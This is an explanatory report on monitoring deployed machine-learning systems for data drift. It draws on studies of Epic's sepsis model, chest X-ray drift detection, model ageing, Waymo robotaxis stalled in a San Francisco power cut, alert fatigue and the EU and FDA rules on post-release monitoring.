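Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and let each hospital fine-tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated this version on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The old version kept running silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

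The new version did better than the old one at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The table shows the new version's results when the threshold at each site was low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
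| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that a hospital could not safely copy another's. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model also still raised many false alarms. Staff looking for sepsis within the next 12 hours would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each real case.

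Training on local data probably helped, but Epic also switched to a different type of model and addressed earlier problems with its method, and the study can't separate the effects of these changes. Wong and colleagues suggest that the old version did badly partly because it used antibiotic orders as an input, which would have helped it recognise patients whom doctors were already treating. All four sites fine-tuned the new version, so nobody knows how well it would have done without local data.

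The alerts may also have affected the labels. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both antibiotics and a test for infection. An alert could prompt those orders and so help make the prediction look correct. Only the new version was sending alerts, so this would bias the comparison in its favour. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

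They also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable then. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. A hospital that relied on the published AUC could overlook such patients.

### Chest X-rays before and during the pandemic

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested whether a shift detector would have picked up the change in data caused by COVID-19. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The model they monitored checks X-rays for 14 findings, such as pneumonia.

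Their main detector combined image features with the model's outputs and compared two samples of 500 images using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). One sample came from a recent 30-day period and the other from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between them. The detector raised an alarm after COVID-19 arrived and again after the first wave ended, both times with a delay. Some delay was inevitable because the recent sample had to fill with new images. X-rays also became less frequent early in the pandemic, so the researchers sometimes had to use a longer period.

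The model's average AUC hardly moved, although the change in the inputs was obvious to radiologists. The shift therefore did not meet the definition of harmful, and the detector's alarm was false, at least for the 14 findings in the test.

That conclusion calls for caution. The labels came from software that extracts findings from radiologists' reports, and the new disease may have affected those reports too. An average over 14 findings can also hide a change in one of them. When the researchers simulated a shift by adding patients from one hospital site, average scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for individual findings moved more. Testing for 14 existing findings also cannot show whether the model is missing a new disease.

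Kore and colleagues treat input monitoring as a supplement to accuracy checks. They argue that a detected shift should prompt a hospital to measure accuracy again, or to check that its audit sample still represents its patients. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital audits 90 men and 10 women a month because its patients were once 90% men. The audit gives an error of 9.2%. If the mix reverses, the real error rises to 18.8%, but an audit of 90 men and 10 women still gives 9.2%.

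The detectors were also much more sensitive to some changes than others. In simulations with 4,000 images per sample, the combined detector detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. A hospital that relies on such a detector may therefore protect some groups of patients better than others. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a later paper on chest X-ray monitoring, builds on this work by examining what action is justified when signals conflict.

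### Do models age?

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reported that 91% of models got worse over time. The figure comes from simulations of deployment on old records, not from a survey of deployed systems. In each simulation, the researchers trained a model on one year of data and tested it on data from up to several years later. They ran 20,000 simulations with random start dates and delays, and measured each model's error relative to its error at launch.

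They applied four types of model to 32 datasets, which gave 128 combinations. The datasets overlap heavily in subject. Fifteen cover flight delays at different US airports, 11 cover share prices, four cover waiting times at outpatient clinics and two cover the weather in Basel. A change in air traffic would affect many of the airports at once, so the 128 results are far from independent.

The study also gives no threshold for how much worse a model had to become to count as degraded, so the 91% could include many small declines. Elsewhere, the researchers call a model accurate while its squared error is less than double the original. If a model initially explains 80% of the variation in the outcome, doubling its squared error would cut this to about 60%, assuming the outcome varies as much as before. That would be a serious loss, but the 91% figure does not show how many models declined that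 much.

They excluded datasets with abrupt changes, which should make decline less likely. But they also kept only combinations in which the model did well at the start, which could make decline more likely, because some of those early results may have been lucky.

The results of Vela and colleagues are better read as evidence that a shift can do harm even when it is too subtle to notice in a plot of the data. They argue instead that model ageing is separate from changes in the data, partly because they picked start dates at random. But a fixed model's expected error depends only on the distribution of inputs and labels, so if that distribution stays the same, the error does too. Random start dates don't rule out a shift, because each simulated model still received newer data than it had trained on.

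The most useful finding is how much a model's durability depended on its type. On one dataset, a neural network did well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. An operator can run this kind of simulation on past records to choose a more durable model or to estimate how soon a model will need checking.

### Hospitals that monitor their models

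Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, examined the records of four deployed clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation. None of them maintained the performance it had shown in validation. Calibration drifted in a consistent way, often before other changes were detectable. This is encouraging for operators because recalibration takes relatively few labels, but the sample is small.

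Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare organisation, uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients are likely to need hospital care, so that nurses can contact them first. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit's monitoring of the model's inputs caught a fault when it detected a shift in mid-2023 in patients' latest results for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood tests. Clalit then ran the model on records from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the shifted values, to estimate how the shift affected predictions.

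A change in one blood test is easy to miss by eye, and this case supports monitoring each input separately. But the comparison was a simulation on past records, so it can show how the fault altered risk scores, not whether correcting it prevented any hospital admissions.

To measure the benefit of monitoring directly, researchers would need to compare patient outcomes under similar systems with and without it, ideally assigned at random. No such study appears to have been published. The closest evidence comes from retrospective tests, like those by Davis and colleagues and by Subasri and colleagues, in which models updated after an alarm did better than unchanged ones. Those tests don't separate the value of the alarm from the value of the update. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that only a few recent reports describe working monitoring systems for clinical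 AI.

Evidence is scarce in other industries too. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, including academic papers, preprints and company websites. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine tested it in a live system. Most evaluations measured technical performance, such as speed or detection, and few measured effects on staff or the business. Evidence is most lacking for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources were tool websites. Some of the companies behind these tools say thousands of teams use their product, which shows demand for monitoring but not that it works.

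### Waymo's robotaxis in a power cut

A system can handle an unusual input correctly and still fail when that input becomes common, as happened in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark across large parts of the city, and many of the driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and blocked traffic.

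Three days later, Waymo explained what had happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars already treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights on the day of the outage, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for an answer.

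The cars had met dark traffic lights before, but less often, so this was closer to an in-support shift than to an out-of-support one. Asking a person is a form of abstention, and it works only while people can keep up with the requests. Suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. They can handle 10 requests a minute with little delay, but at 60 a minute the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request has to wait 15 minutes.

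Residents posted videos of stationary Waymo cars with their hazard lights flashing, and the mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had asked the company to take the cars off the road. Waymo suspended the service that evening, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in stages. The service resumed the next day.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. It announced a software update that would tell cars about a regional power cut so they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and said it would improve its emergency procedures. The update reduces the need for human help, but it also removes some human checks in the situation Waymo had introduced them for. The figure of 7,000 counts only successful crossings, so it does not give a failure rate. An operator could check beforehand whether its staff could keep up by simulating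 every car asking for help at once.

### Alerts, labels and responsibility

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers working on products including chatbots, self-driving vehicles and financial services. The engineers worried less about slow, natural drift than researchers do, because they retrained their models often enough to keep up. Sudden faults in the data caused more trouble, and several engineers kept an older or simpler model as a fallback. They also described *alert fatigue*, in which people receive so many unimportant alerts that they start to ignore them. One engineer estimated that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action.

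These engineers worked at companies that could retrain models quickly, so their relaxed view of drift may not apply to a hospital that waits a year for outcomes. The study is also small and relies on what the engineers said about their work, which may differ from what they do.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of monitoring that uses information from outside the model. As with the music subscription model, the same alarm can have different causes that need different responses. In the paper's example, a website's monitor detects that younger customers are viewing fewer pages. The cause may be a competitor's sale, a change in the data format or just a temporary advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, and the engineer needs market news, error logs and advertising schedules to tell which.

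According to Leest and colleagues, companies already use this kind of knowledge, but not systematically. An engineer might set an alarm to go off if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%, then record the reason only in a chat message or personal notes. When that engineer moves to another team, the remaining team members may not know whether the threshold still makes sense.

In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues counted how many sources reported each difficulty and how many offered at least a partial solution.

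| Difficulty | Sources reporting it | Sources addressing part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear ownership and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Choosing between aims such as coverage and cost | 19 | 9 |
| Late or missing labels | 15 | 8 |
| Badly set thresholds and too many alerts | 15 | 19 |
| Telling drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 |

Researchers and companies have concentrated on detecting drift, while many operators struggle to decide who is responsible and what to do after drift is detected. The most common difficulty, reported in 31 of the 94 sources, was finding which part of a system had caused a problem, and few tools helped with it. These counts are only a rough guide to what matters most, because 39 of the sources were tool websites, and companies have reason to emphasise problems their products solve.

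Alert fatigue persists despite the many methods for setting alerts. Many tools send alerts automatically but leave people to investigate them, so a more sensitive monitor can create more work. One fault may also set off several alerts, and the review lists grouping these and deciding which alerts are urgent as unsolved problems. With the Epic model, staff must check eight patients to find one with sepsis, and a nurse who has dismissed seven alerts may be slower to act on the eighth.

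Without labels, most operators monitor substitutes such as changes in the inputs. Only two sources in the review monitored concept shift. Acting on a prediction can also prevent the operator from getting a label. If a bank blocks a payment that its model flags as fraudulent, the bank may never learn whether the payment was genuine.

Automation can remove labels that an organisation used to get from routine work. When a radiologist reads every X-ray, the hospital can compare the radiologist's findings with the model's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this check disappears if the model reports normal X-rays by itself. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the model classifies as normal. Waiting for reports of harm is unlikely to be enough, because people seldom report problems with medical devices.

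Responsibility for monitoring is hard to assign because the work involves several teams. In healthcare, a data engineer may notice that an input has changed, but only a doctor can judge whether the change matters, and someone else may have the authority to stop the model. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, reports that its interviewees commonly encountered drift in their own work. As its title suggests, it is often unclear who should deal with drift.

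Naveed and colleagues recommend that organisations name who looks after each monitor, who investigates its alerts and who can approve a response. They also advise reviewing thresholds after every change to the model or its data, and testing monitors with past incidents or deliberate faults. The pause at Michigan illustrates part of this sensible advice, because the nurses could report the excess alerts and someone had the power to switch the alerts off.

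### What the EU and US rules require

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. They must have a written plan and actively collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it. Article 26 requires those organisations to monitor the system's operation too and tell the provider about risks.

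The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan must describe future changes to the device's AI model, such as retraining it on new data, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. This removes one obstacle to updating a model after a shift, but the plan is optional and covers only the changes it describes.

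Dolin and colleagues note that the FDA's guidelines for medical software also emphasise statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. But neither Article 72 nor the FDA's system of change plans sets a general limit on false alarms or a minimum number of labels, so companies must still decide how large a loss of accuracy their monitoring should detect.
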